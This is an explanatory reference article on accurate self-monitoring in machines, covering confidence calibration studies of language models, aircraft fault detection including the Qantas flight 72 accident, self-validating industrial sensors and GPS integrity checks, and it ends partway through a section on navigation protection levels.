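# Engineering-grade self-awareness in AI systems: accurate models of a system's own confidence, memory, tools and faults

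## What it means for a system to have an accurate model of itself

Engineering-grade self-awareness is accurate, tested information that a machine has about its own condition: how reliable its answers are, what is in its memory, which of its sensors and tools work, and whether something has gone wrong. The machine may be a flight computer, a factory controller, a robot or a language model, which is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a robot body, over many steps is called an agent.

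Whatever a system holds about its own state, abilities and reliability makes up its self-model. The form varies a great deal. It can be a row of fault flags, a set of equations that predict what each sensor ought to read, or, in a language model, a pattern of activity inside the network. Self-monitoring means keeping the self-model up to date while the system runs. Everyday devices already do some of this, and between them they show what a self-model can cover:

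- Sensors: a car's display shows that dirt has blocked the parking camera.
- Tools: a laptop lists the office printer as offline.
- Memory: a satellite navigator gives the date of its maps.
- Limits: a lift stays put when the load exceeds its rated weight.
- Confidence: a phone draws a circle around the dot on its map, wider where the position is less certain.
- Current errors: a washing machine stops and shows the code for a blocked drain.

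These self-models are narrow. The washing machine has a code for drain faults but none for clothes that come out dirty. A system can have an accurate model of one item on the list and no model of another, so each item needs its own test.

### One subject under several names

"Engineering-grade self-awareness" is a description, not an established term. The fields that study the subject have their own names for it and differ somewhat on what it includes.

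Psychologists use the term metacognition for the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Researchers on language models have borrowed the term but use it loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed their research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no clear definition. Some papers use the term for a model's judgment of its own competence, while others use it for little more than asking a model to revise its answer.

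Aerospace engineers call their version health management. Johnson (2010), in a set of NASA slides titled *System Health Management Methodology/Handbook/Textbook*, listed half a dozen abbreviations for it and defined them all as preventing, detecting, diagnosing and recovering from abnormal conditions. Figueroa and Schmalzel, at NASA's Stennis Space Center, grade such a system by how well it detects anomalies, diagnoses their causes, predicts failures and shows its user the condition of every element.

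Computer scientists usually call this self-aware computing or computational self-awareness. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (2020) defines computational self-awareness as a computing system's ability to recognise its own state, its possible actions, and how those actions would affect it, its goals and its surroundings.

Researchers differ on how rich a self-model must be. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, an account of a 2004 meeting at the US military's research agency, classes a battery gauge as a simple form of awareness. It keeps the term "explicit self-awareness" for a system with a full self-model that its general reasoning can use. *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems*, by Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2011), holds that a self-aware system need not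 be complex. This less demanding standard suits this report, because a simple monitor with known accuracy can be more useful than an elaborate one that nobody has checked.

The definitions also differ on whether self-awareness includes action. Lewis and colleagues separated self-awareness, which is knowledge, from self-expression, their term for behaviour based on that knowledge. Dagstuhl's *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015), the record of a seminar at a German computer science centre, combines the two, defining self-aware computing systems as those that learn models of themselves and their environment, reason with those models, and can act on the result. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, by Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), takes a position in between, counting monitoring as metacognition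 only when its result is available for evaluation or control.

An accurate self-model has no bearing on whether a machine has experiences. A lift with a load sensor has an accurate model of its own load, but nobody supposes that it has experiences. Ji and colleagues define metacognition in AI as a functional capacity and explicitly exclude conscious introspection. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that researchers can measure how well a system's confidence fits its record without first settling whether it is conscious.

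### Holding information, reporting it and acting on it

The standard account of how self-knowledge works comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which supervises it. The meta-level receives information about how the task is going, which they called monitoring, and sends commands back down, which they called control. A student is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't absorbed a chapter, and exercising control when she rereads it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the meta-level uses a model of the object level, and this model is a self-model.

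Monitoring and control can each occur without the other, and in machines it helps to distinguish reporting from both. For example, a car's engine computer can store a fault code without turning on a dashboard light. It can also turn on a light without changing how the engine runs, or cut engine power without displaying a reason.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions to measure how language models hold, report and act on confidence. One measure of confidence was the probability that a model gave to its chosen option. Another was a rating in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the model gave after being shown its own answer. The two correlated only loosely, at 0.3 to 0.4, and the worded rating was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Google's Gemma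 3 27B, a simple formula fitted to the network's activity just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the first measure and 39% in the second. Each measure, including the model's own worded rating, missed some of the information about confidence in that activity.

One experiment tested whether the internal signal affected behaviour by letting Gemma decline questions while the signal was altered directly, by adding a pattern of activity typical of confident answers or its opposite. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. So the signal does drive action, at least in this model. But a model can still decline the wrong questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 56.6% of the questions under a prompt that urged caution, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the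 questions to 69.1% on those it answered. If it had declined only the 36.3% that it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest would have been 100%.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports the opposite failure, control without monitoring, in openly available models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The confidence these models stated while reasoning did not reflect their mistakes. But when the researchers inserted markers of uncertainty at the point of an error, the models could respond and repair it. The study does not establish why the models' stated confidence missed the errors. The models may be biased towards what they have already written, may be unable to check the mathematics, or may register doubt internally but fail to turn it into a number. Larger models may behave differently.

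Behaviour alone does not always show which part has failed. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 language models 524 questions and, after each answer on five of the six tasks, asked the model to keep or withdraw it. The score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones, so a model that always or never withdraws scores zero. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, almost all of which were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. The test cannot show whether the five models that kept nearly all their answers had no information about their errors or had it and did not use it.

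### Calibration and discrimination

Language model researchers have measured confidence more than any other part of a self-model. Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The second is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

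The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

A perfect score on that measure is zero. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

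Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A states 70% confidence in every answer. System B states 90% confidence in each right answer and 60% in each wrong one.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 70 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 |
| B | 60% | 30 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 |

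A is much better calibrated than B, with an ECE of 0 compared with 0.25. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer from A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check. B ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all 2,100 possible pairs, which gives it an AUROC of 1. Someone with time to check 30 answers would find about nine of A's 30 errors, but could find all of B's by checking the 30 answers it marked at 60%.

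B's numbers are still misleading, because someone who accepts every answer rated above 50% would accept all 30 errors. Relabelling 90% as 100% and 60% as 0% fixes this and reduces B's ECE to zero. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same number. Kumaran and colleagues made this kind of correction to GPT-4o's confidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on a separate set of questions, before converting them to probabilities. The adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.046. Any adjustment that keeps the confidence values in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

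ECE changes with how the analyst draws the groups. Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC depends partly on how good the system is at the task, so comparing a strong system with a weak one can mislead. They describe a stricter measure from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides the quality of the confidence judgments by the quality of the answers. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence judgments reflect all the information that went into the answers. They also cite a case in which AUROC and the M-ratio gave exactly opposite rankings of the same models.

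High accuracy does not guarantee either property. In Cacioli's results, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first of 19 models for accuracy but ninth for withdrawing wrong answers rather than correct ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for withdrawal. The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain because strong models make few errors to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on withdrawal partly because it scored 93 points on a task where it had answered only two of 88 questions wrongly.

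### Four conditions for "engineering-grade"

No standards body has defined the phrase, so this reference uses a working standard of its own. A self-model is engineering-grade when it meets four conditions:

1. Its designers specify how accurate it is.
2. Tests compare it with ground truth.
3. Its users know the conditions in which that accuracy holds.
4. It changes what the system does.

A specification needs more than one number. For a fault detector, it needs at least the rate of missed faults and the rate of false alarms, because a more sensitive threshold lowers the first and raises the second. *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on spacecraft and launch vehicles by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, treats false alarms as a risk that the detector itself adds to the design, because the system responds to a failure that does not exist and can lose the mission by doing so. For confidence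 in answers, the specification would give both ECE and AUROC. Some navigation receivers go further and compute a guaranteed bound on their own error.

Ground truth means facts that do not come from the system's own account, such as an answer key or a fault that engineers have caused on purpose to test whether the monitor detects it. The system's wording cannot replace these facts, because a model may say "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated, as Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin observe.

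The third condition is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a good test result holds everywhere. Johnson and colleagues describe a satellite that checks its own rate of rotation. A rate that is too low during a manoeuvre can reveal a stuck valve or debris in a propellant line, but in some phases of a mission the same fault has no detectable effect. Engineers working on NASA's Space Launch System identified more than 16,000 ways for parts to fail, grouped them into about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission, and reduced those to just over 100 cases whose outcome varies with the phase of flight. Language models lack such an orderly analysis, but they need one because, in the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, some models were overconfident across several tasks and others were underconfident on a coaching task.

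The engineers are again more exacting on the fourth condition. Johnson and colleagues score the estimate of the system's state separately from the response, then multiply the probabilities of success for five steps: the detector must be able to sense the fault, it must catch it, the diagnosis must be correct, the system must choose the right response, and the response must work in time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that the one before it did, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time.

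## Aircraft systems that detect their own faults

The simplest protection against a failed part is another copy of it, and for a long time two or three copies seemed to be enough. If an instrument fails in one flight hour out of 10,000 and failures are independent, two copies fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, and three copies once in a trillion.

Those figures hold only if the system can detect that a copy has failed and identify which one. The copies must also fail independently, which means they can't share a design error or a source of damage. Spare copies alone don't guarantee either condition, so engineers added comparisons, self-tests and predictions from physics, which give an aircraft its self-model.

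### Comparing copies

Comparing two copies of a sensor can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. Three copies allow a vote, commonly by taking the median, or middle value. If three sensors read 2.3, 2.4 and 50.6, their average is 18.4, which matches none of them, while the median is 2.4.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an accident to an Airbus A330 airliner, examines a system that detects its own faults. The A330 has three air data units, which supply airspeed, altitude and other measurements to the flight computers. These computers turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. For most measurements, they use the median of the three units' values. If one unit's value stays too far from the median for a set time, the computers ignore the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight.

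The flight computers check themselves in a similar way. Each has a command channel, which calculates how the control surfaces should move, and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the results differ by too much for too long, another computer takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so the same programming mistake is unlikely to appear in both. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea of checking one computation against a different one to Dionysius Lardner's early 19th-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers.

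However, both Airbus teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it would affect both teams' work. This is a serious gap because, according to the ATSB, experts widely agree that software problems behind accidents usually come from flawed requirements rather than faulty code.

### Built-in test

A built-in test is a check that equipment runs on itself. The A330's designers made self-detection the main defence because it is the easiest to act on. A unit that detects its own fault can mark its data as invalid, so every system that receives the data can ignore it.

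The air data unit tests itself when it starts and repeats most of the tests continuously. The tests cover its memory, power supply and processor arithmetic, and whether certain outputs lie within a possible range. In one test, the unit sends a dummy pattern of ones and zeros along an output line and reads it back. Three failures in a row on one line produce a maintenance message, while three in a row on every line produce a warning to the crew and cause the unit to mark its data invalid. This test checks the transmitter and receiver, but not whether the processor has given the transmitter the right flight data.

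The manufacturer estimated that the built-in tests would detect 93.5% of all the unit's failures and 98.5% of failures in the processor module.

### Predicting what a sensor should read

Physics can stand in for an extra copy of a sensor. Many measurements constrain one another, so engineers can use some of them to predict another. This is analytical redundancy, and the gap between reading and prediction is the residual:

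residual = sensor reading − predicted reading

During normal operation, the residual stays near zero, varying slightly because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. When a fault occurs, the residual moves away from zero.

The A330 runs a simple check on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In straight and level flight, this should match the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its body to the horizon. At Mach 0.75 (three-quarters of the speed of sound) or faster, the air data unit compares the two and sends a maintenance message if they differ by 0.6° or more. For example, an angle of attack of 2.3° and a pitch of 2.4° give a residual of −0.1°, which is small enough to ignore. The check runs only in straight and level flight because the two angles can differ in a climb or a turn without a fault.

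A single residual shows that something is wrong but not what, since either the angle of attack or the pitch could be at fault. Several residuals can narrow down the cause. For example, three airspeed sensors, A, B and C, give three pairwise differences. If A drifts, A − B and A − C both change while B − C stays near zero, and no other single faulty sensor produces that pattern. With a good enough model, engineers can apply the same reasoning to sensors of different kinds, including those on spacecraft.

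The threshold has to be wide enough to allow for noise and model errors, so small faults are hard to detect. In *Advanced model based FDIR techniques for aerospace systems*, Zolghadri identifies early and robust diagnosis of small, subtle faults as one of the main issues for future aircraft.

### Detect, isolate, respond

NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for spacecraft engineers, says that after detecting a fault, the next step is to isolate it, which means finding which part it is in. Diagnosis and response follow. On the A330, the computers detect a fault when a unit's value is far from the median. The same comparison identifies the faulty unit, which the computers then ignore.

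Isolation can be the hardest step. Johnson and colleagues consider a fault that is equally likely to lie in any of three parts. A system that can replace only one has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. If there is time, it can try them all. When a spacecraft's actuator (a device that moves something) doesn't respond, the spacecraft can switch to a spare actuator, then to spare electronics, then to a spare computer, until the movement occurs. Where an unexplained fault could be catastrophic, as in a nuclear power plant, the best response may be to shut down.

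An airliner can't shut down in flight, so the A330 reduces its computers' authority in stages as its information about itself becomes less reliable. In normal operation, the computers stop the pilots from exceeding safe limits, for example by preventing a stall, in which the angle of attack becomes so high that the wing loses lift. After certain failures, the computers drop some of these protections. After further failures, they drop them all and move the control surfaces in proportion to the pilots' controls.

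### How engineers evaluate a monitor

A monitor can raise a true alarm, raise a false alarm, miss a fault or correctly stay silent. Before estimating how often each happens, engineers work out the monitor's coverage, which is the share of known faults it could detect in principle. If it covers nine of the ten faults on a list, its simple coverage is 90%. But if the tenth fault causes half of all failures, the monitor covers only 50% of failures. Johnson and colleagues prefer this second figure, which weights each fault by its probability, though neither figure accounts for faults missing from the list.

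Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, calculated the chances of false alarms and missed faults for a monitor that recommends when a crew should escape a failing rocket. A false alarm wastes a good rocket, and a missed fault can kill the crew. Their example averages four pressure sensors to detect dangerously low pressure, which a propellant leak might cause. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average drops by about a quarter, which can look like a leak. If one fails and reads its maximum, the average rises and can hide a real leak. Software can screen out suspect sensors before the averaging, and engineers can measure how much this helps by calculating both error rates with and without the screening. Johnson and colleagues report that when NASA engineers made this comparison for the Space Launch System, a large crewed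 rocket, some screening methods proved much more valuable than others.

Rare faults may take years to appear on their own, so engineers also cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. Airbus did a version of this in software, feeding chosen sensor values into a simulation of the whole flight control system. In 2005, the maker of the A330's air data unit bombarded two versions of the unit with neutrons, because high-energy particles in the atmosphere can corrupt computer memory. The neutron rate was high enough to reproduce long periods of flight in a short test. The newer version went wrong in several ways, most often by shutting down, and the older version's software became corrupt after about a minute.

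During testing, neither version sent the kind of wrong data that later caused the A330 accident. The company had tested the older version, the type involved in the accident, only once, and had used neutrons from the lower end of the high-energy range. A fault-injection test provides much weaker evidence about faults other than those the engineers inject.

### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one hour in 10,000 has a fault, and that a monitor catches 99% of faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of good hours. Over a million hours, the results are:

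| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good hours | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real, so a crew that learned to ignore this monitor's alarms would be right about 99% of the time.

Catching every fault would add only one true alarm, so it would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms would increase it far more. If the monitor raised a false alarm in only one of every 100,000 fault-free hours, there would be about ten false alarms, and about 91% of all alarms would be real.

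A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. If two checks with independent errors must agree before it raises an alarm, it catches about 98 of the 100 faults and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of its alarms are real. The A330's designers used the same principle when they required a disagreement to last for a set time or a test to fail three times in a row. However, a fault can come and go before the monitor confirms it.

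Service records don't always show which alarms were false. Between 2003 and 2008, Qantas recorded 116 events in which its A330s reported a fault in an air data unit, not counting the failure described below. Engineers removed the unit for examination after 24 of these events, and the manufacturer confirmed a lasting fault in 12. The other 12 alarms may also have been real, because many electronic faults disappear when the equipment restarts.

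### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. At 12:40 local time, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. According to the ATSB, the unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another.

The unit detected a fault in its measurements of the aircraft's attitude and motion and marked them invalid, but it kept sending wrong airspeeds, altitudes and angles of attack as valid data.

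The autopilot disconnected within seconds. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was near neither condition. The captain did not trust his main display and flew by other instruments. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls. The nose dropped two minutes after the first wrong values.

The median would have prevented this, but the flight computers did not use it for angle of attack. Two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when air meets the aircraft at a sideways angle, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor on the left. On a 1991 test flight of the A340, a closely related airliner, the computers rejected a correct sensor when the two on the other side were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the software for both airliners. The new version used the average of the left sensor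 and one right sensor, with these safeguards:

1. If either of the two sensors moved too far from the median of all three, the computer kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the disagreement lasted for more than one second, the computer rejected the faulty unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer accepted the next average of the two sensors, without first comparing it with the median or smoothing out a sudden change.

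Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to take a new one. The rule could handle a lasting error, a slow drift or a single spike, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike on flight 72 lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers accepted it.

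Airbus reproduced the event in simulation. The faulty unit gave an angle of attack of 50.6° and the other sensor gave 2.3°, averaging about 26°. The true angle in cruise is usually 2° to 3°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10° to push the nose down.

The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began climbing back to its original height, and the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first drop.

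The aircraft also misidentified the faulty equipment. The command and monitor channels read their sensors at slightly different moments, so the false value reached them at different times and their calculations disagreed. The aircraft therefore reported faults in two of its computers, although both were working as designed. The computers were still accepting data from the faulty air data unit when the second drop began.

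The ATSB found no sign that any built-in test had malfunctioned. The designers had simply not built a test for this failure:

- The test of the output lines used a dummy pattern, not real flight data.
- The false angle of 50.6° was within the range that the unit could send, which ran from −40° to 90°.
- The comparison of angle of attack with pitch needed data that the unit had already marked invalid. It could not have warned the crew in any case, because it produced only a maintenance message.
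- The unit compared its air data with those of the other two units only during take-off.

Airbus had foreseen the danger but not what caused it here. Its safety assessment, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, included a false nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. The only cause Airbus identified was two air data units giving wrong values at the same time, which it expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. The unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include frequent spikes.

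The estimate that built-in tests would catch 93.5% of failures came from that list. A self-test finds the faults its designers anticipated, and its coverage figure doesn't account for any others.

Operating experience could have taught engineers little about this failure, because the ATSB knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation. Two involved the same unit, and only flight 72 suffered a sudden drop. Despite extensive tests, the investigators never established what triggered the failure. The unit met its specification for undetected failures, with an estimated rate of 0.72 per 100,000 flight hours against a limit of 3. That limit counted all undetected failures equally, whether the wrong data were harmless or could make the aircraft pitch down.

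Airbus removed the 1.2-second rule, and by November 2009 all of Qantas's A330s had modified software, according to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*. The unit's manufacturer improved the built-in test to make it more likely to detect this failure.

### When every copy fails together

On flight 72, two of the three air data units worked normally, but in a common-mode failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate parts at once. The calculation that three copies fail together only once in a trillion hours does not include such failures. Suppose again that an instrument fails once in 10,000 hours, but that one in 100 of these failures has a cause that also disables the other two copies. All three then fail together once in a million hours, a million times as often as calculated.

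Designers try to keep redundant components from failing for the same reason. Airbus put the A330's flight computers in separate places, kept their electrical and hydraulic routes apart, and used different hardware and software for the primary and secondary computers. But some causes of failure, such as weather and dirt, can affect every external sensor.

The ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* describes how this happened to an aircraft on 12 September 2015. The A320 measured airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air and have small drain holes to let rainwater out. Maintenance staff later found blocked drain holes in all three probes, although the airline had cleaned them on different dates, the captain's only six days before the flight. As the aircraft climbed away from Perth, probably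 through or near a rain shower, trapped water caused all three systems to give wrong airspeeds at various times.

Voting offers limited protection against this. If one value differs from the other two, the A320's computers discard it. But if two sensors share the same error, the vote can discard the correct value, and if all three values differ, the computers cannot determine which is right. The A320's computers did detect that the airspeeds were unreliable, so the autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. This was a good engineering response because the system stopped relying on airspeeds it had identified as unreliable.

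The crew did not get this information clearly. The alert with the instruction to compare the three airspeeds was off the bottom of the screen, below engine alerts that Airbus had given higher priority. By the time they reached it, the airspeeds agreed again. The procedure therefore led them to conclude that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed and to expect false stall warnings. During the approach to Perth, a real stall warning sounded for six seconds and the crew disregarded it. They landed safely. Airbus has since begun changing the software to put the airspeed alert above the engine alerts and to remove the message about false stall warnings.

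## Instruments that report their own uncertainty

An A330's air data unit marks each measurement as valid or invalid. This works when two other units can take over, but many sensors in factories and chemical plants have no spare, and a slightly damaged sensor may still be useful. In the early 1990s, engineers at the University of Oxford proposed a sensor that would estimate the possible error in each of its measurements, even after a fault.

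### How feedback hides a faulty sensor

The Oxford engineers demonstrated the problem with a flow meter, a valve and a controller. The controller opened and closed the valve to hold the flow at 1 kilogram per second. The meter used an internal temperature sensor to calculate the flow, and when it lost the temperature signal, three things happened:

1. The meter began to read about 6% too high.
2. The controller responded as it would to a real increase, by partly closing the valve.
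3. Within about 30 seconds the reading was back to normal, while the true flow had settled about 6% too low.

Anyone watching the reading would have seen a brief disturbance and then normal operation. A pressure surge in the pipe or a valve that slipped open would have looked much the same, and the controller's response to either would have been correct. The valve's new position was a clue, but operators tend to watch the measurements. The first visible symptom might appear downstream, far from the faulty meter.

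Comparing the meter with other instruments could expose the fault through residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. But the predictions require a mathematical model of the particular plant, which can take hundreds of hours of expert work and is difficult to build for a chemical process. The Oxford engineers wanted to put the checks inside the sensor, because a manufacturer can develop them once and sell them in thousands of units. A sensor's internal signals can also reveal more than its output. In the flow meter, the temperature signal dropped far faster than it could have if the temperature sensor had been working.

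### A best estimate, an uncertainty and a status

Industrial sensors traditionally sent each reading as an electric current of 4 to 20 milliamps, which left no room for information about the sensor's condition. Digital links removed that limit, but manufacturers typically used them to send either a valid-or-invalid flag or a fault code. To set a flag, the sensor must assess whether a reading is good enough without information about how it will be used, while fault codes leave the plant to work out how each fault affects the reading. Henry's *Validation for Micro- and Nano-Sensors* gives the example of a plant with 10,000 sensors of 20 types from 13 suppliers, which could face many thousands of different fault events.

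For each measurement, Oxford's self-validating sensor sends a best estimate, an uncertainty, and a status word describing how it obtained the value. If the estimate is 4.31 and the uncertainty is 0.05, the sensor is reporting 95% confidence that the true value lies between 4.26 and 4.36. The uncertainty accounts for calibration, noise and component quality as well as any fault, so it is useful even when the sensor is working properly.

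The Oxford engineers also suggested how a simple controller might respond to each status:

| Status | How the sensor obtained the value | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Normal calculation | Control as usual |
| BLURRED | Live data, corrected for a fault | Make gentler adjustments |
| DAZZLED | Past data, because current data are useless, perhaps only briefly | Hold the current setting |
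| BLIND | Past data, because the loss looks permanent | Switch to manual control or another sensor |

A further status, SECURE, means that the value combines several sensors with no known faults.

The engineers tested the design on the same temperature fault. In a conventional meter, the temperature reading fell to about −110°C and the flow reading shifted by about 7%. Their prototype marked the temperature DAZZLED, then BLIND once it had identified the cause. It marked the flow only BLURRED, because flow depends weakly on temperature. Uncertainty rose from about 2°C to 7°C for temperature, but only from 0.008 to 0.0095 kg per second for flow, on a flow of about 2.5 kg per second. A single flag for the whole meter would not have shown that the fault affected flow much less than temperature.

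A sensor with no usable data can still give an estimate from its history. Suppose that it last read 60, with an uncertainty of 5, and that the true value has never changed by more than 3 units per second. Ten seconds later, the last reading supports an estimate of 60 ± 35. The long-term record, in which values averaged 50 and stayed between 0 and 100, supports 50 ± 50. The sensor combines the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one:

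best estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

uncertainty = 1 ÷ √(1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the estimates and u₁ and u₂ are their uncertainties. The result is about 57 ± 29. It assumes that the plant is behaving as it did before, which is false if a sudden change in the plant broke the sensor.

Air bubbles in a liquid are a harder test, because they disturb the vibrating tube that this type of meter uses to measure flow. In an experiment that Henry describes, bubbles caused an error of about 20% in the raw reading. The meter corrected the reading, changed its status to BLURRED and raised its reported uncertainty from about 0.2% to 2%. The corrected reading stayed close to an independent measurement of the flow. This is good evidence that the correction worked but weaker evidence that the reported uncertainty was accurate, because checking a 95% range requires counting how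 often the true value falls inside it over many runs.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to understate uncertainty. The Oxford engineers expected the opposite. They argued that customers who used the figures every day would notice if a sensor was less accurate than it reported.

Some faults are invisible from inside the sensor. A slow drift, for instance, can look exactly like a real change in the plant. Several self-validating sensors measuring the same thing can catch it, and their uncertainties show how much disagreement to tolerate. Two readings x₁ and x₂ are consistent if:

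|x₁ − x₂| < √(u₁² + u₂²)

With uncertainties of 0.05, the limit on the difference between two readings is about 0.07. Readings of 4.31 and 4.43 therefore disagree, but a reading of 4.37 agrees with both, so software has to search for the largest group in which every pair agrees. In Henry's simulation of three sensors, one began to drift at 100 seconds while its status stayed CLEAR. The software gradually reduced that sensor's influence and excluded it at 275 seconds.

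### What industrial standards require

The British Standards Institution published a standard for these measures of data quality in 2005, but the self-diagnosis standards in wider use ask for less. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a measure called diagnostic coverage, which is the fraction of dangerous failures that a device's automatic tests detect. Functional Safety Insights (2017) gives the example of a transmitter that has 347 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which its tests detect 313:

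diagnostic coverage = 313 ÷ 347 ≈ 90%

That figure assumes the safety controller can recognise the transmitter's fault signal. If it can't, the plant depends on periodic manual tests, which would find 338 of the 347 failures, but only when someone carries them out. The automatic tests can also fail. Analog Devices, a chip maker, points out that one machinery standard assumes a device's diagnostics fail dangerously no more than half as often as the safety function they check. The company advises designers to calculate whether this is true.

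The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The IEC's draft of the next edition (2025) adds requirements for diagnostic functions. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

NAMUR, a German-based association of companies that run chemical and similar plants, has a recommendation called NE 107 for sensors and actuators. According to PROFIBUS, an industrial communications organisation, it requires devices to sort all their diagnostic information into four categories. Endress+Hauser, an instrument maker, describes them as follows:

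- Failure: a malfunction has made the signal invalid.
- Check function: the signal is temporarily invalid, for example during a test.
- Out of specification: the device is operating outside its permitted limits.
- Maintenance required: the device still works but is nearing the end of its life.

These categories solve the problem of thousands of incompatible fault codes, but they don't give the size of the possible error. An operator may know that a flow meter is out of specification but not whether its reading is off by 1% or 20%.

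### How a navigation receiver checks itself

Satellite navigation engineers went further and set a limit on how often the reported uncertainty could be too small. They started with a simpler check of whether the satellite measurements agreed. A GPS receiver needs its measured distances to at least four satellites to calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock. If a fifth distance disagrees with the position calculated from the other four, at least one of the five is wrong, but the receiver can't tell which. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and look for the one whose removal makes the rest agree.

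In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, "integrity" means that users can trust the system not to mislead them. According to Stanford's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, when a receiver's measured distance to one satellite doesn't fit its distances to the others, the cause may be a faulty satellite or a disturbance to the signal, such as one in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere.

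### Protection levels

Small errors can pass a consistency check, so an aircraft also needs a bound on the remaining error. Its receiver calculates this bound, called the protection level. In the United States, the receiver uses information from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), run by the Federal Aviation Administration. Ground stations at precisely known positions monitor the GPS signals, and WAAS broadcasts corrections with an uncertainty for each one.

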